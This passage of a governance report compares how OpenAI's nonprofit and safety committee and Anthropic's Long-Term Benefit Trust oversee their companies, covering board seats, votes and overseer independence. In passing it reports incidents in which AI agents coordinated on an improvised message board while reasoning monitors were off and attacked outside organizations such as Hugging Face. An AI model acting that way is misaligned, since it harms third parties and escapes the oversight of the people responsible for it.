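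### The annual report and the committee's own statements

Under the California agreement, the company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was presumably due by late October 2026, although the agreement sets no exact date. OpenAI hadn't published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. News coverage since then doesn't seem to mention one, but the company could have posted it without attracting much attention.

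Even a report published on time might contain little about oversight. The agreement makes the company responsible for the report, so the company describes its own year. The report has to demonstrate progress toward the mission, but OpenAI could try to do that by citing medical research, cheap access to ChatGPT and charitable grants, without mentioning the SSC. Not For Private Gain has asked for much more, including an account of the committee's part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack and the circumstances of each delay.

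The committee has said very little in public. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of its newest member, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, on 9 September, he said that rapid progress and the difficulty of alignment made the committee's responsibility "more important and more challenging than ever". Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, said he expected Christiano to strengthen its work. Neither discussed a particular decision. Astra had been released six days before the announcement, so any review of that model took place before Christiano joined.

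OpenAI's newer procedures might leave a better record. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the committee had to sign those documents, it would be much clearer who had approved what. In November the company also began letting outside organizations assess its models and safeguards from within, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. The assessors, who include the research groups METR and Apollo Research, could find out whether the safeguards work, but that would not show whether anyone outside management had decided they were good enough.

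### The critics' reading and OpenAI's reply

Despite its account of the Hugging Face attack, Not For Private Gain reports only "early warning signs" that the nonprofit isn't overseeing the company as closely as the agreements intended. It rates OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsher assessment by critics one year after the restructuring, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and that it was "never realistic" to expect the company to put the mission ahead of profit.

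OpenAI's public reply is mostly about safeguards. The company describes better isolation of its models, wider monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment, and it cites the pauses as proof that it will slow down when necessary. This is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI doesn't care about safety, but it doesn't address whether the nonprofit is overseeing the company. A company with an excellent safety department and an inactive committee could truthfully write the same posts.

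Not For Private Gain and OpenAI disagree more directly about the company's written policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements. Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down", partly because it deals largely with models released outside the company, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal use. OpenAI said the new document applies the relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework*, which "remains the foundation" of its approach.

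OpenAI seems right that a document written for regulators can be narrower without replacing the broader policy, but the broader policy is out of date. As of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't revised it since April 2025, so it predates the restructuring and doesn't mention that the committee can halt a release. An employee who checked it to see who makes the final decision would read that the leadership decides and the committee provides oversight. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and the revision would be an obvious place to state when the committee's approval is required.

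A dated log of the committee's work since September 2024 would do most to settle the dispute. For each major release, pause and restart, it would need to record what management first proposed, when the committee heard about it, what the committee asked for and how many days those requests added. OpenAI could leave out the technical details.

The log would then give the date and length of each of Kolter's two requests. If it showed that managers wanted to release Astra in August and the committee made them wait, the designers would have their best example yet. If it showed that the committee learned of the pauses only after managers had decided on them, and that managers never asked it about the restarts, the critics would be largely right. If managers' proposals became more cautious after the first formal request, that would be some of the first real evidence of a quiet owner influencing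 managers' decisions.

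## How Anthropic's trust has used its power over the board

Anthropic's trustees can appoint and remove directors but, unlike the SSC, have no right to halt a release. Their public record therefore consists mostly of appointments and the dates on which they gained the power to make them.

### Class T stock and its timetable

Anthropic planned for such a body almost from its founding, and put a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first funding round in 2021. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company reworked the legal design and looked for trustees. When it closed a later round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. It also gave the investors in that round and later ones a board seat of their own.

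The stock lets the Trust elect and remove a set number of directors and entitles the trustees to notice of certain transactions. A blogger obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and described it in a 2024 AI Lab Watch post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. According to the post, Anthropic had to give the Trust five days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total votes. The blogger would have preferred a threshold of 2%. Five days is also very little time for trustees who might first have to find new directors.

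Morley and colleagues explain that each increase in the Trust's share of the board, from one of five seats to three, depended on time or on how much money Anthropic had raised. A reader's comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted the rule for the last increase, which would take effect on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

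The funding condition was met before the deadline. The last step took effect in November 2024, so the board must have made its determination around March of that year. Requiring the board's determination gave directors whom the Trust hadn't chosen some influence over when it would gain its majority. They don't seem to have abused that influence, since the Trust became entitled to a majority two and a half years before the final deadline.

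### Four appointments

The Trust was slow to use its new seats.

| Seat | When the Trust could fill it | Director | Appointment | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | September 2023, as planned | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent | Announced May 2024 | About 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | About 10 months |
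| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official | By April 2026 | At most 17 months |
| Fourth | Not public | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | 14 April 2026 | Unknown |

In 2024, AI Lab Watch asked why the first appointment was late and how the Trust had selected Kreps, but had found no answers. The Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, did cite reasons for appointing Hastings, namely Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

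Liddell's appointment is harder to trace. R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) noted that Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with only three appointments, those of Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. But when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board, which means at least four of the seven. Of the remaining directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei are founders and Yasmin Razavi represents the preferred stockholders (investors from the company's private funding rounds), which leaves Liddell. loops reached the same conclusion by elimination. It is very likely right, but the public should not have to infer which directors were chosen by a body created for public accountability.

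Anthropic kept its 2023 promise that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, but that majority came 17 months after the charter first entitled the Trust to one. Good board candidates are hard to find because they need to understand the industry without having a stake in a competitor or a large customer. The Trust was also short of trustees, with three in April 2026 instead of five.

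If only Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board after Hastings did in 2025, and nobody left, the board after he joined consisted of the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. The 2024 charter gave the common stockholders one seat, the preferred stockholders one and the Trust three. Unless Anthropic had already changed the charter, one of the Amodeis was sitting in a seat that the Trust could have filled. The trustees may have been content to leave a founder there. If so, that unannounced decision was their most important one about the board that year.

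### How one empty seat changes a vote

loops read the charter that Anthropic had amended in September 2026 and counted seven seats. The common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. The preferred stockholders elected Razavi. The Trust had four seats, but only Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan were serving, because it hadn't replaced Kreps. If a vote was tied, the chief executive decided it, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

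Suppose the board votes on whether to postpone a model's release, and the directors chosen by the Trust want to postpone it but the others don't.

| Board | Votes to wait | Votes to go ahead | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven seats filled | 4 | 3 | The company waits |
| Kreps's seat empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie and the release goes ahead |
| Kreps's seat empty, and one of the others wants to wait | 4 | 2 | The company waits |
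| All seven seats filled, and one of the Trust's choices wants to go ahead | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |

If the Trust loses one director, it therefore loses its majority, and the tie-break makes that loss worse. Ordinarily a tied motion fails, so a tie would stop management from doing anything that needed the board's approval. With the tie-break, management wins ties on motions it proposes as well as on those it opposes.

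Even on a full board, the Trust's four directors have a majority of only one, which is little use unless they nearly always agree. If each had a 90% chance of opposing management on some question, and they decided independently, all four would oppose it only about 66% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, all four would do so 41% of the time. Directors do talk to each other, so the real odds could be better or worse.

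A vote to dismiss the chief executive would be different, because he would have a conflict of interest and couldn't break the tie. If he couldn't vote, the Trust's three directors would outvote Daniela Amodei and Razavi three to two. If he could still cast his ordinary vote, the result would be a three-three tie and he would keep his job. So a board with an empty seat might have been able to dismiss Dario Amodei but not to postpone one of his products, which probably nobody intended.

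Kreps resigned in May, so the majority that Anthropic announced on 14 April lasted at most 47 days. The seat was still empty in October, and neither Reuters nor the Associated Press named a successor in their reports on the share offering. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. This is accurate because the phrase refers to seats, including the empty one, but a reader could easily take it to mean a majority of the people voting.

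The 2024 and 2026 charters both give the Trust a one-seat majority on the board, with three of five seats in the first and four of seven in the second. Of the two added seats, one went to the Trust and the other to the common stockholders.

### Founder LLC and the seventh director

The November 2026 share offering ended the preferred stockholders' right to elect a director of their own. Founder LLC, which holds 50.1% of the general vote, now decides the elections of all three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

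A majority of the seven founders decides how Founder LLC votes, with one vote each, so four people can settle it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if they can't form a majority, Founder LLC's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. If Class A holders favoured a proposal by 60 to 40, Founder LLC's votes would split the same way, and the public would in effect decide. When the founders do form a majority, the company warns, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A founder who gives away 98% of his or her shares still has a say in how Founder LLC votes. The founders' special share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

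The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trustees could outlast the founders. But according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the Trust now elects only three of its four directors directly and nominates the fourth, who can't join or be removed from the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee.

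Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts controlled companies such as Anthropic. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating committee. Anthropic is a controlled company because of the Trust's power over its board, so that power allows her to help decide whether the Trust gets its fourth director.

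If the committee refuses every nominee, the seat stays empty and the board is split three to three. The effect depends on whether the chief executive's tie-breaking vote survived the offering. The October count may not describe the present rules, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before listing. If the tie-break remains, the founders can keep the Trust from having a working majority without amending the charter. If it is gone, a tie would block management's proposals as well as the Trust's, giving both sides a reason to agree on a nominee. The committee can also use its veto for good reasons, such as rejecting a nominee who works for a competitor.

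The Trust fills four of the seven board seats, but the trustees can freely choose and remove only three of those four directors. Anthropic's prospectus says the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" its directors, and "generally" may well refer to this exception.

Anthropic may have added this condition for the offering, since loops's reading of the charter from before the offering mentions no such limit on the four seats. If so, the Trust lost power, and it may have agreed to the loss. Under the 2024 charter, changing the Class T provisions required the support of at least 75% of the board. With six directors serving, that is five votes, so at least two of the three directors chosen by the Trust would have had to vote for the change. The Trust's own appointees would then have helped to weaken it, much as the board of OpenAI's nonprofit proposed to give up its control in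 2024.

There are innocent explanations too. The condition may predate the offering and be part of a separate Voting Agreement, to which the Trust seems to be a party. loops noticed that the charter refers to this agreement and thought it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, but Anthropic hadn't published it. The trustees may also have accepted the condition in exchange for something. If the five-day rule was still in force, they were presumably entitled to advance notice of the offering, since it created a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. There is no public information about what they did with any notice they received.

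### What the trustees can't do

The Trust can't itself run the company, dismiss the chief executive or vote down a merger. To stop a project, the trustees would first have to persuade the directors they had chosen. If that failed, they could replace three of them, but would then need either the committee's consent to a suitable fourth director or the support of a director the founders had elected.

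Replacing the chief executive would take the same steps. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, thinks that trustees who disagreed with the board would need to replace directors and might be unable to replace most of them. The rule for the fourth seat supports his view, because removing three of the seven directors wouldn't replace a majority.

The Trust's designers meant it to influence directors through their incentives rather than by giving them orders. That requires a credible threat to replace directors, and the Trust can make that threat to at most three of them.

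### Whether stockholders can override the Trust

In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked. The stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and the details were secret. The post claimed only that the published facts were consistent with the Trust having no power.

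The same blogger then obtained the charter, which was more reassuring than they had feared in the post. Anthropic needed its stockholders' approval, by one of two routes, to amend the provisions that protect the Trust, and the requirements became stricter in November 2025.

| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route 1: separate votes of three groups | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
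| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Route 2: one vote of all general voting stock, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |

Either route also required 75% of the board. On a full board of seven that means six directors, so the three directors the Trust hadn't chosen would have needed the votes of three of the four it had chosen. If the Trust's four directors had all opposed an amendment, it would have failed, however many stockholders wanted it. AI Lab Watch called the findings "a small positive update". In the comments under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, after trying to work out who held which shares, the blogger tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable".

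This correction to the original claim applied only to the charter. The blogger suspected that the stockholder override Anthropic had disclosed in 2023 was in the trust agreement instead, and two years later loops came to a similar view. The amended charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent.

The charter protects the Class T share, but the trust agreement governs the trustees who hold it. If a supermajority of stockholders could amend that agreement, they could require the trustees to elect the stockholders' preferred candidates. The Trust would then lose its independence, even though the charter would be unchanged and the share would still elect the same number of directors. Someone who has read only the charter can't rule this out.

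loops called on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement, and thought the company might do so as part of the share offering. Their full text would settle most of the dispute. It should show what size of majority can change the Trust, whose votes count towards it, and whether changing the agreement also requires the board's approval.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust by acting together. The likely mechanism is Class E stock, which Anthropic is issuing to employees other than the founders and which carries votes only on a limited set of matters.

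The second route in the older charter required 85% of the vote. If that rule still applied, the founders would need Founder LLC's 50.1% plus about 70% of the Class A holders' 49.9%. Outside investors could therefore block an attempt to abolish the Trust. On thezvi's reading, the founders now need their employees' support instead. This should reassure people who worry mainly about investors, because investors couldn't abolish the Trust over the founders' objections.

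In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had no vote, but the board gave way after they threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat if they opposed the trustees, and they might also have a formal say in overruling them. They own stock, so they have a financial interest in the outcome, but they may also care about safety more than most investors do, and some joined the company for that reason. The trustees would be most secure if the founders and the staff disagreed with each other.

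Not everyone regards an override as a defect. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's, although they don't think it resolves the underlying conflict between mission and profit. Without some override, a terrible mistake by a handful of trustees could be nearly impossible to correct. But an override works just as well against trustees who are right. A high threshold helps prevent that only if the people who can reach it don't all benefit from the same decision.

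According to KSL, Anthropic's filing also considers what would happen if the Trust's Class T stock ceased to exist or passed to someone not bound by the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but they would no longer answer to a body created to enforce them.

### Evidence of use beyond appointments

The Trust isn't publicly known to have removed a director. Kreps resigned, and loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. There is also no public report of the trustees refusing a structural change, and none of them has given testimony comparable to Kolter's account of two delays at OpenAI. Kolter gave that account because he was a witness in a lawsuit. Anthropic's trustees may have asked for test results many times without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

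The Trust is on record as giving advice, which doesn't count as using a reserved power. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes the Trust as advising on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, but gives no example of a decision that changed as a result. Advice can still be influential, particularly when it comes from people who can replace some of the board.

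The best indirect evidence is the roles now held by the directors the Trust chose. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, and that Hastings is the lead independent director. If the committee examines new models closely, the Trust has affected Anthropic's safety decisions through its appointments, as its designers intended. thezvi objects that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four directors it has chosen was an AI safety researcher, though Narasimhan has spent years getting medicines past regulators, which is relevant to deciding whether a risky product is ready.

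In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks as its models become more capable. It dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, included the change among its complaints in a statement accusing Anthropic of retreating from its promises. Nobel laureates and a co-founder of a rival AI company signed the statement.

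This was just the sort of decision Anthropic created the Trust for, since the old commitment could have cost the company a great deal of money. It is unclear whether the trustees were consulted or what they advised, and Mint's report doesn't mention them. Anthropic may have asked for their views and recorded the answer, and the trustees may have agreed that a company that pauses alone only lets less careful competitors get ahead. thezvi found similar reasoning in the prospectus, where Anthropic says the whole industry has to slow down together.

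The Trust was slow to appoint directors, so its choices were not a majority of the board in February. Narasimhan didn't join until April, which means the Trust had chosen at most three of the six directors. If the rewrite came to a vote, those directors couldn't have blocked it on their own, at least if the chief executive could already break ties. If the Trust had appointed a third director to the five-member board in November 2024, when it was first entitled to, its choices would have been a majority. No evidence suggests that they would have voted against the rewrite.

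The Trust's directors again lacked a board majority in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked outside organizations during misconfigured tests. In a letter to Congress, the company blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It isn't clear whether the trustees saw the letter before it was sent, asked for the test records or discussed the incidents with their directors. Morley and colleagues' account of the trust agreement suggests that the trustees could have requested the records and that the company would have needed a good reason to refuse. A written request for the records from that month would be the first clear example of the second grade of use at Anthropic.

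Dario Amodei has defended the company's record by listing decisions that he says required sacrifices. According to Mowshowitz's summary, these include delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content very aggressively, clashing with the US defence department and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions required sacrifices. They would be good evidence for the quiet-owner view if Anthropic's managers had made them partly because they expected the Trust to object otherwise. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei doesn't mention the Trust as a reason for any of them.

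## Whether the overseers are independent and well informed

Managers have little reason to anticipate objections from overseers who share their goals or who learn of decisions too late to change them. OpenAI's overseers are very close to the company, which should help them find things out but makes it harder for them to oppose it. Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from the company's success, but they are also more distant from it and so depend more on what it chooses to tell them.

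### Who chooses the overseers

The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose new members of their own board. Altman is one of them, so he has a vote on who joins the body that oversees his company. Taylor and D'Angelo, two of the three people he proposed for the board in November 2023, still serve on it.

Anthropic's chief executive has less formal influence, because the trustees only have to consult the company about their successors. But Morley and colleagues report that the company chose the first trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, and nine people have served so far.

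| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 |
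| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

The Trust had all five members only until December 2023, when Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. It has had three or four members since April 2024, when Christiano left for a government job. When it had three, most recently between August and October 2026, two members could presumably outvote the third on the choice of company directors. Kahn reports that one seat was still vacant after Stubbs joined.

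Morley and colleagues say the one-year terms are meant to make trustees reassess each other regularly. Short terms also make it easy not to re-elect a trustee who has become a nuisance, and the company gets to comment on the replacement. There is no public sign that a trustee has been dropped for this reason. Bahl and Robinson praised Anthropic's leadership when they left, but they did so in the company's own January announcement (Anthropic, 2026), where criticism would have been surprising. It would be better evidence of independence if the trustees elected someone over the company's objections.

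Until recently, outsiders had to rely on summaries of these rules from the company or its lawyers. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among them, so investors and critics can now read the agreements themselves.

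### Two boards with nearly the same members

According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation had ten directors in early September 2026, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. As Foundation directors, those nine owe loyalty to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. They must balance the mission against stockholders' interests when they act for the company, except on safety and security, where they must consider only the mission.

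The directors' duties coincide on paper when they decide whether a model is safe to release, but differ when the Foundation and the company have to bargain. For example, investors might offer the company $50 billion on condition that the Foundation gives up some of its Class N rights. If the company's board needed the money and voted to ask for the change, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether to agree. Nearly all of its members would already have voted for the request as company directors.

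Recusal, in which a director with a conflict stays out of a decision, can't fix this because almost nobody would be left to decide if all nine stayed out. The restructuring agreements instead require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so the overseers learn their duties to the nonprofit partly from an officer of the company they oversee. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. Having one would probably help the board more than the training in a negotiation like the one above.

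A reasonable argument for the overlap is that the company's directors see its budgets and board papers and can question its executives in person, whereas a separate nonprofit board would get much of its information second-hand. Parent organizations often put their own people on a subsidiary's board for this reason, and it usually does little harm because both organizations want the subsidiary to make money. OpenAI's nonprofit, however, has control for the cases in which it should want something other than profit for the company.

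The restructuring agreements partly addressed this. They required at least one director besides Kolter to sit only on the nonprofit's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI's first two appointments of the year didn't help meet this requirement. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY were joining both boards.

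Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September almost certainly met the requirement. The Foundation announced that he would also be a non-voting observer on the company's board, but an observer isn't a director, and the agreements count Kolter as a nonprofit-only director even though he has observation rights too. In the announcement, the Foundation mentioned the commitments to the two attorneys general but didn't expressly claim that the appointment fulfils this one.

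Christiano also seems more independent than the agreements required, partly because few boards appoint someone so openly critical of the company. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, but then founded a separate research organization and became one of Anthropic's first trustees. On the day he joined the Foundation's board, he wrote publicly that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch.

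If nobody else has joined or left, however, Kolter and Christiano have only two of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. To reach a majority of six, they would need four directors who also sit on the company's board. They may have more influence on the SSC. In September 2024 its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. If all four still serve, Christiano is the fifth member, and he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority.

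### What a test of independence measures

The restructuring agreements also require most of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the company's board decide whether an outside relationship disqualifies someone. Altman is the only executive on the board, so every other director counts as independent under a narrow definition.

Not For Private Gain reports that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market as of early September. Vélez and Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo's company, Quora, operates the chatbot platform Poe, another major customer, and Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.

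Stock exchanges have more precise tests. Under Nasdaq's rules, which would bind OpenAI only if it listed there, a director isn't independent if, within the past three years, he or she worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, apart from board fees. An executive of one of the company's customers isn't independent if the customer's payments exceed 5% of the company's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. The board must also find that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement.

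Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $20 billion and a bank paid it $100 million a year. The limit would be $1 billion, so the bank's chief executive would pass easily. But the bank would have a strong interest in when the next version of the product came out. As a director, the chief executive could stay out of any vote on the bank's own contract, but probably not out of every decision to release a model that the bank might use.

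A more basic problem is that these tests don't measure independence from stockholders, which overseers of a mission also need. Exchanges designed the tests to protect stockholders from managers. Nasdaq doesn't regard owning even a large number of shares as a bar to independence, since a big stockholder has a strong reason to watch management.

Delaware's courts can look beyond financial interests. In a 2003 case about Oracle, a judge found that two Stanford professors weren't independent enough to investigate directors who had close ties to Stanford, although neither professor stood to gain any money. But courts examine such ties only after someone has sued. They also have no test for an overseer who simply agrees with management about most things, and it's hard to see how they could have one.

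Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent than OpenAI's directors. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic wrote that the trustees, who hold no equity, are paid only "for their time and service", but it didn't give the amount. A modest fee would hardly influence a former chair of the Federal Reserve, but a large one could give some trustees a reason to want another term.

A ban on equity doesn't deal with future jobs, such as the one Cuéllar took at Anthropic in August. When he became a trustee in January 2026, he was planning to return to Stanford University in July and run two programmes there. He and the company therefore probably discussed the Anthropic job while he was still a trustee. They may have done so around 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems, which gave the Trust unusually good reason to question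 management. He may have stepped back from the Trust's business during those discussions. Nasdaq's three-year test wouldn't have caught this either, because it covers only past employment. Barring former trustees from working for Anthropic for a year or two would remove the problem with fairly few drawbacks.

### What the overseers are told

OpenAI's overseers have better formal access to information than Anthropic's. Nine of them attend the company's board meetings as directors, and Kolter and Christiano can attend as observers. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on its board. They receive advance notice of certain transactions but have to request other information. Their right to request it is broad, but it only helps if they know what to request. Morley and colleagues mention no duty on the company to tell the trustees about a security incident unasked. The directors whom the Trust chose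 might tell them, if their duty to keep board business confidential allows it.

Attending board meetings helps an overseer much less if management hasn't told the board about a problem or doesn't know about it. OpenAI's 2023 directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, even though they were the company's only board. In 2026, management itself lacked information both before and after the attack on Hugging Face.

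Not For Private Gain has reconstructed much of the timeline. OpenAI's agents began communicating on an improvised message board on 12 May, and a team at the company noticed that month but didn't understand the significance. The attack came two months later. OpenAI didn't realize that its own models were responsible until about a week after that, when Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July. The company has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning weren't running on the tests in question.

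So OpenAI's managers couldn't have told the SSC that week who was behind the attack. They could have told it about the earlier warning signs, but it isn't publicly known whether they did. The committee must have known about the attack by 21 July, since OpenAI disclosed it that day and gave the committee oversight of the investigation. Vélez's and Vince's appointments were announced the same day, so neither can have had much part in what came before. By 11 September Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents. InternetUA reports that OpenAI didn't reply when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach to safety since those incidents.

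Even less information is available about when Anthropic's trustees learned of the three incidents the company disclosed on 30 July. Not For Private Gain attributes them to a misconfiguration involving an outside vendor, which the trustees could not have noticed on their own. The Trust's membership was also changing, with Bernanke joining in July and Cuéllar leaving in August.

Either company could publish the date its overseers were first told about each incident, which would show whether they heard in time to act. The dates wouldn't reveal any technical secrets.

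### Staff, time and Taylor's testimony

The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The best-known hires work on grants. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the programme on making society more resilient to AI, and Jacob Trefethen leads the life sciences programme. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive and, as far as Not For Private Gain could tell, no staff for the SSC.

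The committee may get help from the company's own staff instead. That would ease its staff shortage without making it more independent. An employee who prepares the committee's briefing on a failed safeguard may report to the manager responsible for that safeguard.

Bret Taylor's remark at trial about a "grantmaking organization" sounds worse out of context. He had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it didn't. He described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and said the nonprofit was "not a research organization". This is accurate as an answer about research, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the nonprofit's job isn't to do safety research.

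But Taylor chairs both boards, and when he explained how the company and the nonprofit divide their work, he assigned safety to the company and didn't mention the nonprofit's committee that can stop a release. That same day, Kolter told the court about the committee's two delays. Taylor's answer is therefore poor evidence of what the committee does, but somewhat better evidence of how OpenAI's leaders think about the nonprofit when they aren't choosing their words for a regulator.

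The Foundation gave a fuller description in September, when it announced Christiano's appointment. It wrote that the SSC "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI" and that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment also partly addresses the complaint about resources, since Christiano can judge technical evidence that other directors would need staff to explain.

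However, he too is part-time, and he will remain a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. He will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. The recusal protects the government from his conflict of interest but doesn't restrict what he does at OpenAI. It also means that one of the people best qualified to test frontier models won't take part in the government's testing.

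Anthropic's trustees seem no better staffed. They can request information and resources from the company. Their administrative trustee is a Delaware trust institution with a narrow role, mainly to keep the Trust under Delaware law. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of them has been an AI safety researcher by profession since Christiano left in 2024.

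Part-time trustees can't follow much of what a company the size of Anthropic does. thezvi gives its headcount as about 5,300. If four trustees each spent one day a week on the Trust, they would work about 200 days a year in total. Anthropic's employees together do that much work in about 18 minutes of the working day. Whoever prepares the trustees' papers therefore has a lot of influence over which few things they look at closely.

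Two or three analysts who answered to the overseers, and whom the company couldn't dismiss, would reduce that influence for very little money. The Foundation could easily afford to hire them itself. The Trust's single share pays no dividends, so its trustees would probably have to ask Anthropic for the money.

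## How dominant shareholders and foundations use control of other companies

A year in which the OpenAI Foundation or the Trust overrules nobody is worrying only if other controlling owners overrule their managers more often. Google's, Meta's and xAI's models come from companies where one or two people have enough votes to choose the board. Outside AI, charitable foundations have controlled some large companies for generations, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey.

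### AI developers with a dominant shareholder

Founders can sell most of a company to the public and still control it if their shares carry ten votes each. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Big investors have fought the practice for years, but many of the companies they most want to own use it.

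| Company | Dominant shareholder | Share of the votes | Share of the stock | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | 52.7% | About 6% | Directors and employees |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13% | Chairman and chief executive |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | About 82.4% | About 42% before its share offering | Chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer |

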